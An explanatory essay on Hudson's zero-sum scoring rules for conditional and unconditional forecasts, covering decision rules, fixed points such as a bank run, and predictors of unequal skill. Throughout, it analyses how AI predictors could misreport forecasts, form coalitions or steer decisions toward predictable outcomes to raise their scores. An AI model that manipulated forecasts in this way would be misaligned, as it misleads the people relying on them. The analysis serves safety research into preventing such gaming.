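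The theorem guarantees more than a single predictor rewarded for good outcomes can. Such a predictor could report an even gamble as a near-certain middling result, as in the earlier example. Under the zero-sum log score, that false report loses 3.91 on average to an honest rival, so the decision maker learns the full distribution for the chosen action. The theorem also applies to a decision maker who would rather toss a coin between two prospects than take either one, a preference that no reward for a single predictor can accommodate.

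The theorem doesn't show how predictors would reach an equilibrium, and Hudson doesn't address that question. When both predictors report 0.20 for action 1, neither gains by moving to 0.21, because the decision maker still takes action 2. A predictor gains only by raising its forecast for action 1 above 0.25. A predictor that compares all possible reports will find this improvement, but one that makes only small adjustments as it learns may not.

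### Why the decision maker has to be optimistic

Optimism is useful because, as the single-predictor case showed, overrating an action leads to a test of the forecast, while underrating it can prevent one.

Suppose the decision maker believed the less favourable forecast instead, and one predictor falsely reported that action 1 was certain to fail. If both predictors honestly reported 0.25 for action 2, the decision maker would take action 2 and both would score zero. The other predictor could not change this decision by reporting honestly on action 1, and even a forecast of zero for action 2 would only produce a tie. If the decision maker breaks such ties in favour of action 2, neither predictor can gain by changing its report, so the bad decision can persist. A milder lie, such as 0.20 for action 1, would not be stable, but the other predictor could raise its score only by lying about action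 2 in turn. The zero-sum score only makes predictors indifferent about which action the decision maker takes, and whether one of them can gain by correcting a mistake depends on the decision rule.

In practice a decision maker might find optimism hard to maintain. If one adviser says a treatment will probably work and another says it will probably kill the patient, few people would ignore the second. In equilibrium, the forecasts for the chosen action agree, so the decision maker never has to ignore a pessimistic forecast for that action. But they must be willing to ignore one if the forecasts conflict, because the proof depends on what would happen if a predictor changed its report.

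Hudson therefore proposes a less extreme alternative, the mean-max rule, which averages the forecasts for each action and chooses the action with the best average. This rule also gives a quasi-strictly proper combination, but only with two predictors and a decision maker who satisfies the independence axiom. Someone who satisfies it and prefers prospect A to prospect B also prefers any mixture of A with a third prospect to the same mixture of B with that prospect. The axiom ensures that a more favourable forecast from one predictor always makes the average more favourable. Anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies the axiom, but the person who prefers the coin toss does not.

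Suppose there are two predictors and two outcomes. A predictor can be honest about the action its rival rates highest and report that all the others are certain to fail. Ignoring exact ties, that action then has the best average forecast, so the decision maker takes it. The false reports don't affect the predictor's score, and it gains from any error in its rival's forecast for the chosen action. In equilibrium, therefore, each predictor must be honest about the action it rates highest. If that action were not truly the best, the predictor would have to be understating the best action's chance of success. Its rival could then gain by being honest about the best action and reporting that the rest are certain to fail.

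With three predictors, a single dissenter may be unable to shift the average enough to change the decision. Suppose that one action has a 90% chance of success and another has a 70% chance, but all three predictors report 10% for the better action and 70% for the worse one. The decision maker takes the worse action, and everyone scores zero. Even if one predictor claims that the better action is certain to succeed and the worse one certain to fail, the averages are 40% and 47%, so the decision maker still takes the worse action and the false consensus is an equilibrium.

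Two of the three predictors could break this equilibrium together. If both report 90% for the better action and zero for the worse one, the averages become 63% and 23%. On the log score, each of the two gains 0.88 and the third loses 1.76. Hudson's preprint proves that the mean-max rule works for any number of predictors if we count only equilibria from which no group can profitably deviate. This is an odd condition to rely on in AI safety, where designers usually hope their systems won't form coalitions. Two predictors are enough for the main results, so a designer can avoid using more.

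### Forecasts for the actions not taken

Under the optimistic-max rule, a predictor has no incentive to misreport on actions that the decision maker rejects, but usually it has no strict incentive to report accurately on them either. A large error is still risky, because a rival can make the rejected action look just good enough for the decision maker to take it and still have the more accurate forecast.

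The two-action example shows how much error this allows. Suppose that both predictors honestly report 0.50 for action 1. To get the decision maker to take action 2, a predictor must report slightly more than 0.50 for it, although the true probability is 0.25. That report gets a log score of about −0.693. The predictor gains only if the other predictor's forecast for action 2 scores worse, which happens when that forecast is below about 0.08. Any forecast for action 2 between 0.08 and 0.50 can therefore be part of an equilibrium.

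If the true chance under action 2 were 0.45, the range would narrow to between about 0.40 and 0.50. Forecasts for actions nearly as good as the best one must therefore be nearly accurate, while those for much worse actions may be far off. The range also depends on the score used. With the Brier score and a true chance of 0.25, it extends down to zero. Hudson notes that the log score gives an infinite penalty for a false forecast of zero, while the Brier score does not. No score gives the narrowest range in every case, because the range depends on the decision maker's preferences and on which probabilities are likely.

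A reader can therefore trust the forecast for the chosen action and the claim that the rejected actions are no better, but not the forecasts for the rejected actions themselves. This is a serious limitation if, for example, a developer wants to use those forecasts to train another model.

Hudson's disagreement-seeking rule makes honesty about every action strictly the best policy. If the predictors disagree about any actions, the decision maker must take one of those actions. If they agree about every action, it takes the one that looks best. Suppose there are two predictors and one makes a false forecast. The other can correct that forecast and copy the rest. The decision maker must then take the only action they disagree about, and the predictor that corrected the forecast gains. The only equilibrium is therefore complete honesty, in which the predictors agree and the decision maker takes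 the best action.

The disagreement-seeking rule depends on the predictors knowing the probabilities exactly. Suppose they agree on 0.500 for action 1 but report 0.250 and 0.251 for action 2. The optimistic-max and mean-max rules would both select action 1. The disagreement-seeking rule would select action 2 because of a 0.1 percentage point difference, even if action 2 were a catastrophe. Separately trained models almost never agree to the last decimal place, so in practice the rule would select actions for reasons unrelated to their merits. Hudson acknowledges this weakness. The rule does prove that strict honesty about every action is possible in principle without a random choice, but it is unsuitable for real decisions.

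### Are other scores possible?

Hudson also claims that no other kind of score can do this. The preprint's uniqueness theorem states that if a symmetric scoring rule and a decision rule are together quasi-strictly proper, the score must be zero-sum, apart from an added constant. This is too strong as worded, because the preprint's definition of quasi-strict properness restricts only what happens in equilibrium. A designer could change the scores for some combinations of reports that never occur in equilibrium. The resulting rule would no longer be zero-sum plus a constant, but it could have the same equilibria.

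The conference version closes this gap by strengthening the definition. Whatever action the decision maker takes, and whatever the others report, each predictor must now do strictly better by being honest about that action. The theorem also requires the score to work for any complete and transitive preferences. The conference version also replaces the constant in the formula with a term h(p_−i), which may depend on the other predictors' forecasts. This term does not depend on the predictor's own forecasts or on the action taken, so it creates no reason to lie or to steer. With this term, the scores need not add up to zero, and Hudson sets the term to zero in the other theorems.

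Even the revised claim appears to have a counterexample. Suppose there are two predictors, and a predictor's zero-sum score is doubled whenever its rival's forecast for the chosen action gives some outcome a probability above 90%. For any given action, a predictor cannot affect its own multiplier, so honesty remains strictly best. An honest predictor still expects at least zero. If one predictor expects a positive score, the other must expect a negative one, so in equilibrium both expect zero. The rest of the proof works as before. The new score treats all actions, outcomes and predictors alike, but it is not a difference between two proper scores plus a term for the rival's forecasts. The theorem therefore seems to need a further condition, perhaps that a predictor's own forecast and its rival's contribute to the score separately.

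A weaker claim is easier to defend, at least for the optimistic-max rule. Under any score that works for all preferences, an honest predictor among honest rivals must receive the same amount for every action. Suppose instead that everyone is honest and a predictor would score higher under action B than under the best action, A. For some preferences, the decision maker will like B almost as much as A, so the predictor can change the decision by exaggerating B's merits very slightly. The exaggeration lowers its score by less than the switch to B raises it, so honesty is not an equilibrium. The counterexample meets the requirement because it always gives an honest predictor among honest rivals zero, but an ordinary accuracy score does not, because it gives higher scores for more predictable outcomes.

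Hudson concludes that honest conditional forecasting is unlikely to arise by accident and that developers must deliberately build a zero-sum score into training. The weaker claim supports most of this. Adding more predictors does not help if each earns an ordinary accuracy score, because each would still score better when the decision maker chooses a predictable action. The reward for predictability has to cancel out, and the zero-sum score is the simplest known way to achieve that with a symmetric rule.

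## Many actions, vague actions and random choice

The main theorem assumes that every action on the list is fully described, but in practice the descriptions leave out details. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks how lunch would turn out at each nearby restaurant without saying what they would order there. The forecast for a restaurant can then influence what the diner orders, and so how lunch turns out.

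Suppose the diner at one restaurant would order the chef's special after a good forecast and a cheap soup after a bad one, because a bad forecast makes an expensive meal seem a waste. The diner has an 80% chance of enjoying the special and a 10% chance of enjoying the soup, so 80% and 10% are both accurate forecasts for "eat at this restaurant". A single predictor's expected log score is −0.500 if it forecasts 80% and −0.325 if it forecasts 10%. It therefore does best to forecast 10%, which leads the diner to order the soup.

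*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* calls an outcome "forecast-invariant" when it meets the missing condition, which is that the chance of each outcome no longer depends on the forecast once the decision maker has taken the action.

The diner can get closer to this condition by naming the dish as well as the restaurant. The forecast might still affect the choice of drink, but that matters less. As noted earlier, a single predictor's error under the quadratic score is at most L/2, where L is the forecast's influence on the true chance. If naming only the restaurant leaves L at 0.4, the error can reach 20 percentage points. If naming the dish reduces L to 0.04, the error is at most 2 points. Whenever L is below 1, only one forecast is accurate, so the predictor cannot choose among several.

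Describing actions in more detail makes the list longer. Ten restaurants with twenty dishes each give 200 actions, and adding a choice of five drinks gives 1,000.

### Searching by halves

Hudson shows that the decision maker does not need a forecast for every action. They can split the list in two, ask what will happen if they choose from each half, keep the better half and repeat. Suppose there are eight dishes, and the diner's chances of enjoying them are 40%, 70%, 55%, 30%, 60%, 85%, 50% and 20%.

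| Comparison | First option | Honest forecast | Second option | Honest forecast | Diner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dishes 1–4 | 70% | Dishes 5–8 | 85% | Dishes 5–8 |
| 2 | Dishes 5–6 | 85% | Dishes 7–8 | 50% | Dishes 5–6 |
| 3 | Dish 5 | 60% | Dish 6 | 85% | Dish 6 |

A vague action like "dishes 5–8" in the first forecasts becomes precise because everyone knows how the diner will choose among those dishes. The argument works backwards from the last comparison, where the diner chooses between two single dishes. The main theorem applies there, so the diner takes the better one. Both predictors can foresee this at the second comparison, so a pair of dishes is worth exactly as much as the better dish in it. The theorem then applies to the two pairs and, by the same reasoning, to the two halves.

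Each comparison halves the list, so choosing among n actions takes about log₂ n comparisons: three for eight actions, ten for 1,000 and twenty for a million. With 1,000 actions, each predictor makes about 20 forecasts instead of 1,000. The diner can split the list in any way, for example by cuisine, then restaurant, then dish. The diner loses this freedom when choosing at random in proportion to how good each option looks, because the split then affects the probabilities.

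The search is also the reason Hudson sets the constant in the zero-sum score to zero. In a single comparison, a constant bonus is harmless because the predictors receive it whatever happens. In a search, the number of comparisons, and so the total bonus, can depend on the predictors' answers. Suppose the diner first compares dish 1 with the pair of dishes 2 and 3. Keeping dish 1 ends the search, while keeping the pair leads to a second comparison and a second bonus. Suppose also that the bonus is 0.1, and that the diner has a 70% chance of enjoying dish 1 and a 65% chance of enjoying the better of the other two. A predictor can report 71% for the pair so that the diner keeps it. This lowers the predictor's expected log score by less than 0.01 and earns it the extra 0.1. The conference version's more general term, which may depend on the rival's forecasts, causes problems even when every path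 has the same length, because a predictor's early answers affect which questions the rival faces later, and so what the rival forecasts.

Even with the constant set to zero, a problem remains if the same two predictors answer throughout and add up their scores. The backward argument treats each later comparison as a fresh game, but a predictor's earlier forecasts may still give it a stake in the final outcome. Suppose the rival always reports the honest forecasts in the table. The first predictor could report 60% for dishes 5–8, 60% again for dishes 5–6, and then 86% for dish 5 in the last comparison. An optimistic diner takes dish 5, whose true chance is 60%. The first predictor gains 0.183 in each of the first two comparisons and loses 0.204 in the third, so it gains overall.

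The example shows that constant honesty is not always a safe policy. It does not prove that the search fails in equilibrium, because the rival could defend itself by exaggerating the merits of dish 6. A designer could avoid the problem by using a separate pair of predictors for each comparison, so that no predictor enters a later comparison with a stake in an earlier one.

### Finding the best action in one comparison

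Capable predictors can shorten the search further. The decision maker first has a model predict which action they will choose, and rewards it with an ordinary accuracy score. They then compare that action with "anything else on the list", using the zero-sum score. If the model predicts dish 6, the two predictors report 85% for dish 6 and 70% for the rest, since dish 2 is the best of those. The diner chooses dish 6 after one comparison, however long the list is.

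A wrong nomination lengthens the search but should not change the result. If the model nominates dish 2, the comparison is between 70% and 85%, so the diner rejects dish 2 and searches the other seven. The search therefore leads to dish 6 whichever dish the model nominates, and the model scores best by nominating it.

The first forecast is not zero-sum, and Hudson confirms that the proof requires this. This brings back an ordinary accuracy reward, though in the idealised setting the model can influence only how long the search takes. In practice, people may treat a nominated action as the default and examine the alternatives less carefully. The model would then be rewarded for naming whichever action people most reliably accept. The forecast for "anything else" is also likely to be the weakest, because if the nominations are usually right, the decision maker rarely chooses another action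 and training provides few outcomes to check it against.

The nominating model should probably also take no part in the comparison. If it did, and the final choice were in doubt, it could improve its first score by biasing its later forecasts towards the action it had named.

### Choosing at random among acceptable actions

So far the decision maker has wanted only the best action, but some uses also require accurate forecasts for the other actions. Suppose developers are training a system that proposes actions, much as a language model proposes continuations of a text. They would like to reward each proposal according to its outcome, but in a live environment they can carry out only one, so they have to reward the rest according to predicted outcomes. A predictor that favoured predictable actions would teach the system to propose those instead of good ones.

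The optimistic-max rule does not solve this problem, because in the two-action example it allowed any forecast between about 8% and 50% for the worse action. If the decision maker sometimes takes that action, the only equilibrium forecast is the true 25%.

Hudson proves that, in equilibrium, both predictors are honest about every action that has a positive probability, however small. The proof covers any decision maker who believes the most favourable forecast for each action and whose method of random choice meets two conditions. In the conference version, the conditions are that making an action look better never reduces its own probability to zero, and that making an action look worse never reduces another action's probability to zero.

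Each predictor's expected score in equilibrium is zero, but with random choice this could be the sum of a loss on one action and a gain on another. Suppose there are two predictors and the first loses on action X and gains on action Y. It could remove the loss by copying the rival's forecast for X. If the rival's forecast was the more favourable, the decision maker was already relying on it, so nothing else changes. If it was the less favourable, X now looks worse, but by the second condition Y keeps a positive probability. Either way, the first predictor ends up with a positive expected score, which is impossible in equilibrium. Both predictors must therefore expect zero on each action separately. Changing the probability of any action then has no effect on their expected scores, so each does best to be honest about all of them.

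A third condition makes the decision itself correct. Changing an action's forecast must not affect the other actions' probabilities if that action has no chance of being selected before or after the change. With all three conditions, the decision maker gives every action the same probability they would give it if they knew the truth. They can therefore restrict the draw to actions they would accept with full information, and a catastrophic action keeps a probability of zero. Unlike the single-predictor method, which *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) also summarises, Hudson's score needs no correction for each action's probability, so the decision maker does not have to know the exact probabilities.

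A suitable rule might take the best action 90% of the time and otherwise draw from all the actions with a success rate of at least 50%. A similar rule that draws from all the above-average actions breaks the third condition. Suppose three actions have success rates of 80%, 50% and 5%. The average is 45%, so a fully informed decision maker would include the first two. If both predictors report 30% for the third action, the average rises to 53% and the rule excludes the second action. Neither predictor can gain by correcting the forecast, so the mistake can persist.

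Forecasts for actions outside the draw can still be inaccurate, but the decision maker at least learns that those actions are unacceptable. That may be enough for training feedback, since the developers can give all of them a low reward. A more serious limitation is that the theorem holds equally for a probability of one in a billion and one in ten, while a model in training learns only from the outcomes it gets. Developers would have to take the second-best actions often enough to collect useful data.

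Random choice can also help a decision maker who wants only the best action but finds it hard to be optimistic. Under Hudson's random-max rule, the decision maker picks a predictor at random and takes the action it rates highest. In equilibrium, all the predictors rate the same action highest, so the random pick doesn't affect which action is taken. A predictor gains by correcting a false consensus because the decision maker might pick it and act on its prediction.

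The preprint also proposes averaging all the forecasts but occasionally leaving one predictor out, and claims that this works for any number of predictors. The earlier example, in which three predictors all understate the better action, suggests that it doesn't. A dissenter can change the decision only when one of the others is left out, and only by understating the worse action. The decision maker still takes the worse action the rest of the time, so if omissions are rare, the dissenter loses more than it gains. The conference version does not include this rule.

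### Comparing the forecasts

All these results assume that the list covers every response the decision maker might make, including ignoring the forecasts, and that the decision maker can rank whole distributions of outcomes. The second assumption is more demanding than it looks in the examples, where there are only two outcomes and a forecast is a single number. Hudson wants forecasts over far more outcomes, because they carry more information, but concedes that people start to struggle with ten or more, and sometimes with fewer.

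Research on choices between gambles supports this concern. *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (2026) distinguishes three sources of difficulty: the number of outcomes, how the probability is spread across them, and how badly any single outcome summarises the whole. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) analyses experiments in which people chose between lotteries with known payoffs and probabilities. Their rates of inconsistent choice ranged from 16% to nearly 30%, depending on how hard the comparison was. Forecasts of what a policy or a medical treatment will do are much harder to compare than cash lotteries.

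Caspar Oesterheld, who co-wrote *Decision Scoring Rules*, raised this objection in discussion with Hudson. The paper's rules for a single predictor require a person to rate one outcome after it has happened, which seems much easier than comparing huge distributions beforehand. Hudson replied that it is safer for a person to see the distributions and choose between them than for a specified utility function to in effect determine the choice, because optimising for such a function can lead to harms it doesn't account for. Hudson added that this assumes people can work out what the predicted observations really mean, which is an unsolved problem.

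Oesterheld was not persuaded that this favours the zero-sum score, because a person using his rules can also look at distributions and choose for themselves. He also worried that judging distributions gives predictors more reason to deceive, because they benefit from finding actions whose distributions look good, whether or not the actions are good. The theorem does not protect against this, because it defines the best action as the one whose true distribution the decision maker ranks highest. If that ranking depends on how the distributions are presented, honest forecasts will lead to the action whose distribution is presented most appealingly.

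Hudson has since suggested a way to help the reader, though nobody appears to have tested it. Two further models would take turns grouping the outcomes into clusters with shared features. Ideally, the first would offer as few clusters as possible while ensuring that no further split would change the decision. The forecast would serve as the record of fact, so neither model could invent outcomes, but each could still choose which truths to emphasise. Hudson thinks these models should be separate from the predictors, so that an incentive to persuade the reader does not distort the forecasts.

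## Zero-sum scoring of forecasts that name no action

Most forecasts are unconditional. A newspaper that reports a 60% chance of recession doesn't say what the central bank will do, and its readers will react in many ways. Nobody could list every reaction and ask for a forecast for each. A trainer can still apply the zero-sum score to unconditional forecasts, but the score guarantees less than it does for conditional ones.

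In a 2024 forum post, Hudson worked out the case with no decision maker and no list of actions. As in the first worked example, there is only a function f, which gives the true chance f(p) of an event once people have read the forecast p.

### One public forecast and one secret forecast

With two predictors, the outcome could depend on both forecasts in complicated ways. Hudson's sequential setup avoids this by letting the public see only one. The trainer chooses a predictor in advance and publishes its forecast. The rival reads that forecast and then makes its own, which stays secret until the outcome is known. The trainer then applies the zero-sum score.

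The rival cannot influence anything, because the true chance is already f(p) when it makes its forecast. A strictly proper score therefore gives it a reason to report f(p) honestly, which earns it G(f(p)) on average. The published predictor's expected score is then

s(p, f(p)) − G(f(p)) = −d(p, f(p)),

where d is the shortfall of a forecast compared with an honest one. The best possible result is zero, and the published predictor gets it only if p = f(p), which means only at a fixed point.

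In the first worked example, f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p and the only fixed point is 0.6. A predictor working alone did best on the log score by publishing 0.82.

| Published forecast | True chance, which the rival reports | Published predictor's log score | Rival's log score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.693 | −0.688 | −0.005 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.673 | −0.673 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.65 | −0.653 | −0.647 | −0.006 |
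| 0.82 | 0.71 | −0.638 | −0.602 | −0.036 |

Publishing 0.82 still makes the event easier to predict, but the rival benefits more because it can report 0.71, so the published predictor loses 0.036. Zero-sum scoring makes a bigger difference with the Brier score, under which a lone predictor did best by claiming certainty. The published predictor's zero-sum score is then −(p − f(p))², so it now loses 0.04 by claiming certainty and nothing by reporting 0.6.

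The slope of the score shows why small exaggerations no longer pay. For a lone predictor, the term that rewarded influence was g(p) × f′(p), which was positive at the fixed point. Subtracting the rival's score changes it to

(g(p) − g(f(p))) × f′(p),

which is zero at every fixed point, however strongly the forecast affects the outcome.

Treutlein and Hudson had already studied this difference in scores, which they call regret, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. They compare a forecaster with an expert who knows f(p) but not the outcome, and who is scored on the events that the forecaster's predictions brought about. They prove that, under some technical conditions, the forecaster's average regret goes to zero exactly when its average error does, even if its forecasts keep moving from one fixed point to another. If the expert were instead scored on the events that its own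 forecasts would have caused, low regret would again require the forecaster to exploit its influence.

### What the equilibrium guarantees

By Hudson's first theorem on unconditional forecasts, if a fixed point exists, all predictors report the same one in any equilibrium of the sequential setup. If several exist, no predictor prefers one to another.

Neither Hudson's preprint nor the conference version includes this theorem or a second one, which Hudson cut to save space. For proofs, the forum post refers readers to an online technical appendix that it describes as slightly out of date. The first theorem can be proved in a few lines. By publishing a fixed point, a predictor guarantees itself a score of at least zero, since no secret forecast can beat an accurate public one. Any other forecast loses to an honest rival. The published predictor therefore chooses a fixed point, the rival repeats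 it, and both score zero. The same argument works with more than one rival.

Requiring a fixed point to exist is a mild condition, because every continuous f has at least one. For a yes-or-no event, f(p) cannot be below p when p is 0 or above p when p is 1, so f(p) must equal p for some p from 0 to 1.

A sharp cut-off can break this condition. In the intensive care example, a forecast of 70% or less leads to a true risk of 90%, and a higher one leads to a true risk of 20%, so no forecast is accurate. Repeated retraining would move the forecast back and forth across the cut-off. In the sequential setup, the published predictor loses whatever it forecasts, but it loses least by reporting exactly 70%. Its loss on the log score is then 0.116, compared with more than 0.53 for any higher forecast. A lone predictor would also report 70%, so adding the rival doesn't help the patient.

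### Why the rival must see the public forecast

The result depends on the rival reading the public forecast before making its own. Otherwise, the published predictor could raise its score by causing an outcome the rival did not expect.

The bank run example from Oesterheld and colleagues shows how. If p is the published chance of a run, the true chance is

f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

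so the fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. Suppose the rival has to commit to a forecast without seeing the public one, and it says 10%. If the other predictor also publishes 10%, both score zero. If it publishes 90% instead, readers withdraw their money and the true chance becomes 90%. The published predictor then gains 1.76 on the log score, because its rival is still predicting a safe bank.

Choosing the public forecast at random does not solve this. Suppose both predictors submit forecasts, and the trainer then tosses a coin to decide which one to publish. If one predictor submits 10%, the other can submit 75%. Publishing the 75% forecast makes the true chance 77%, and the second predictor gains 1.26. If the trainer publishes the 10% forecast instead, the true chance stays at 10% and the second predictor loses 0.95. It gains 0.16 on average, so 10% is not an equilibrium.

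Hudson's second theorem generalises this to any zero-sum score, any number of predictors and any forecast except the one that gives every outcome the same probability. For each such forecast, some continuous f makes it a fixed point but not an equilibrium when the trainer picks the public forecast at random.

With two predictors and the Brier score, the condition is simple. If the rival reports a fixed point p*, a predictor that reports p instead gains, on average,

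(p − p*) × (f(p) − p).

This is positive when publishing p pushes the true chance past p, away from p*. In the first worked example this never happens, because the true chance always lies between the forecast and 0.6, so under the coin toss a predictor cannot gain by moving away from 0.6. In the bank run it happens around all three fixed points, so a predictor can gain by moving away from any of them. The forecast that Hudson's theorem leaves out does not appear to be an exception. If 50% is a fixed point but publishing 70% makes the true chance 90%, a predictor gains 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 by moving from 50% to 70%.

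The rival's forecast must also stay secret until the event. Treutlein and Hudson describe a prediction market in which the public forecast is a weighted average of the traders' forecasts. In equilibrium, the limit on each trader's error is proportional to the trader's weight, so the traders with little influence are the most accurate. A reader would do better to follow them than the market, but if everyone did, their forecasts would start to influence the outcome. The rival in the sequential setup is like a trader with no weight. If its forecast leaked and people acted on it, it would have a reason to exaggerate to improve its score.

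Treutlein and Hudson also imagine an oracle with two parts, one that makes the forecast and one that updates the oracle's beliefs about the world. The forecasting part receives an ordinary accuracy score against those beliefs. The only equilibria are fixed points if both parts choose at the same time, but if the forecasting part moves first and anticipates the update, it exploits its influence as a lone predictor does. In the first worked example, it would publish 0.82. A predictor can safely move first in the sequential setup because the rival's score cancels the benefit of a more predictable world.

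### Choosing among several fixed points

An accurate forecast can still be part of a disaster, as the bank run shows.

| Published chance of a run | True chance | Log score alone | Log score minus an honest rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.325 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.673 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.325 | 0 |
| 0.97 | 0.94 | −0.252 | −0.015 |

A lone predictor would publish about 97%, which makes a run almost certain. A rival removes the incentive to do that, along with any incentive to publish 10% or 90% instead of the less predictable 60%. But the predictor also has no incentive to publish 10% instead of 90%, since it scores zero either way.

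*Conditional Prediction with Zero-Sum Training Solves Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2023), a forerunner of Hudson's paper, also argues that a predictor with no incentive to shift outcomes has no incentive to avoid shifting them. Any small additional motive could therefore determine whether the predictor chooses a safe bank or a failed one.

Without such a motive, the choice depends on how the system finds its forecast. Suppose a modeller repeatedly publishes the last observed frequency of runs. Errors shrink from one round to the next near 10% and 90%, because the true chance moves by less than the forecast does, but they grow near 60%. A modeller who starts at 55% therefore drifts down to 10%, while one who starts at 65% ends up at 90%.

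A predictor that improves its zero-sum Brier score in small steps, taking its own influence into account, moves in whichever direction narrows the gap between p and f(p). That gap is widest at 30% and at about 77%. The predictor reaches 10% if it starts below 30%, 60% if it starts between those points, and 90% if it starts above 77%. It can therefore settle on a fixed point that ordinary retraining would move away from.

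Treutlein and Hudson see some safety in this dependence on starting points, because the system at least does not optimise its choice of fixed point for a goal that people do not share. This is a real advantage if most fixed points are acceptable, but a much smaller one if, as here, one of the two stable fixed points is a bank failure.

Readers can keep a very bad outcome from being a fixed point only if they are both willing and able to prevent it. Suppose the central bank guarantees all deposits whenever the published chance of a run exceeds 50%, and this cuts the true chance to 5%. Then 60% and 90% are no longer accurate, and only the safe fixed point remains. By contrast, individual depositors who read a 90% forecast can protect themselves only by withdrawing their money, which helps cause the run. Hudson mentions the hope that readers' efforts at prevention will make very bad fixed points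 rare, but does not consider it a robust argument.

The newspaper could truthfully say afterwards that its forecast had been accurate. In *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, King and Mertens (2023) argue that people are right to be suspicious of predictions that bring about their own truth, and that automated prediction makes the problems with them worse. Not every fixed point deserves this suspicion. A forecast that the sun will rise tomorrow is also accurate once published, but nobody would call it self-fulfilling. In the discussion of *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, one of the paper's authors agrees that the term, as usually used, may require at least two possible fixed points, and adds that having only one is probably safer.

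Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that people could use a predictor that reports fixed points, but only in cases where there is a single fixed point and it is desirable. There is only one whenever L, the forecast's influence on the true chance, is below 1. The bank run doesn't meet this condition near 60%, where raising the forecast by one percentage point raises the true chance by about 1.2 points. The condition is hard to check because, in their model, the predictor knows f but the person asking does not.

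A unique fixed point can also lead to poor decisions. Suppose the intensive care unit replaces its cut-off with a gradual rule, under which the share of patients given extra care rises evenly from none at a predicted risk of 65% to all at 75%. The only fixed point is about 68%. The forecast is accurate, but only 31% of these patients get care that would reduce their risk of death from 90% to 20%. Conditional forecasts would have told the unit both risks. Hudson accepts that fixed points generally serve people less well than decisions made with full information, and regards the sequential setup as very much a second-best solution. However, developers may be more likely to adopt it, because it is closer than conditional prediction to the way they already produce forecasts.

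## When the two predictors are not equals

Hudson's main theorem assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities. Two separately trained models will differ in skill and information, so a change that makes the world easier to forecast may help one more than the other. Hudson says that loosening this assumption is the main theoretical work still to do.

### What remains of the incentive

Hudson proves no theorem for unequal predictors, but the definitions already show how much of the steering incentive remains. With two predictors, a predictor's expected score when the decision maker takes action a is

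S = d(r_a, q_a) − d(p_a, q_a),

where p_a is its own forecast, r_a is the rival's, and q_a and d are, as before, the truth and the shortfall of a forecast. Suppose the predictor knows q_a and the rival does not. An honest report makes the second term zero, so the predictor receives d(r_a, q_a), the whole of the rival's error. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence on the log score and the squared difference between the two probabilities on the Brier score. The informed predictor therefore prefers the actions on which its rival is most wrong.

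In the two-action example, where the true chances are 50% and 25%, suppose the rival knows nothing and always says 50%, and the decision maker averages the forecasts. If the informed predictor is honest, the averages are 50% and 37.5%, so the decision maker takes action 1 and both predictors expect the same log score. If the informed predictor instead reports 20% for action 1, the average for that action falls to 35%, and the decision maker takes action 2. The informed predictor then expects a log score of −0.562 and the rival −0.693, which gives the informed predictor a lead of 0.131. A lone predictor gained the same amount from this lie, because a rival that always says 50% gets the same log score whatever happens.

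A predictor can gain less from dishonesty when its rival is more accurate. Suppose the rival's shortfall is at most ε for every action. A fully informed predictor's expected score is then at least zero if it reports honestly and at most ε whatever it reports, so dishonesty can gain it at most ε. This limit shrinks roughly with the square of the rival's error. If the true chance is 50%, the rival's shortfall on the log score is 0.005 when it reports 55% and 0.0002 when it reports 51%.

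The log score penalizes errors about rare events much more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event has a 1% chance and the rival predicts 0.01%, the shortfall under the log score is 0.036, as large as for a rival that is off by 13 percentage points on an event with a 50% chance. Under the Brier score, the same error produces a shortfall of less than 0.0001. With several rivals, the predictor gains their average shortfall, so a single weak rival among ten adds a tenth as much to the gain as it would alone.

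Often neither predictor has the true probabilities, and each calculates its expected score from its own forecast. Suppose their forecasts match for every action except one, for which the first predicts 30% and the second 40%. If the decision maker takes that action, the first predictor expects to gain 0.022 from the second's error, and the second expects to gain 0.023 from the first's. They cannot both be right, but both have an incentive to get the decision maker to take that action, much as two people with different opinions are both happy to bet.

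### Why a small gain can still do great harm

The limit ε applies to the predictor's gain, but the decision maker's loss can be far larger. Suppose the rival in the two-action example correctly forecasts 50% for action 1, and its forecast for action 2 gradually improves. The decision maker still averages the forecasts, and the informed predictor honestly reports 25% for action 2.

| Rival's forecast for action 2 | Reports for action 1 that make the decision maker take action 2 | Predictor's gain | Decision maker's chance of a good outcome |
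|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 25% | 0.131 | falls from 50% to 25% |
| 40% | below 15% | 0.050 | falls from 50% to 25% |
| 30% | below 5% | 0.006 | falls from 50% to 25% |
| 26% | below 1% | 0.0003 | falls from 50% to 25% |

The predictor's gain from misreporting nearly vanishes, but the harm stays the same. The decision maker never tests the false prediction about action 1, so the predictor is not penalized for it, and even a gain of 0.0003 makes misreporting the best policy.

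This calculation assumes that the rival's forecasts stay fixed. A rival that expected the lie could punish it by reporting that action 2 was certain to fail. If the informed predictor had said 0.9% for action 1, the averages would then be about 25% and 12.5%, the decision maker would take action 1, and the informed predictor would lose 1.67. Lying for a gain of 0.0003 would be worth that risk only if the informed predictor put the chance of such a response below about one in 6,000. A rival that learns and responds therefore protects the decision maker much better than one that does not.

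The optimistic-max rule gives stronger protection. The informed predictor can no longer make action 1 look bad by underrating it, because the decision maker believes the more favourable forecast, which is the rival's 50%. It can mislead the decision maker only by overrating another action, and if the decision maker takes that action, the forecast is scored against the outcome. Suppose the predictors receive the Brier score and the rival is never wrong by more than 5 percentage points. The informed predictor's forecast for the chosen action cannot be further from the truth than the rival's, or it would expect a loss. So neither forecast overrates that action by more than 5 points, while the rival underrates the best action by at most 5. The chosen action is therefore at most 10 points worse than the best one.

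Hudson's preprint says that under both of these rules, a little noise in either predictor's forecasts will at worst lead to a nearly optimal action. The conference version limits this claim to "reasonable preferences".

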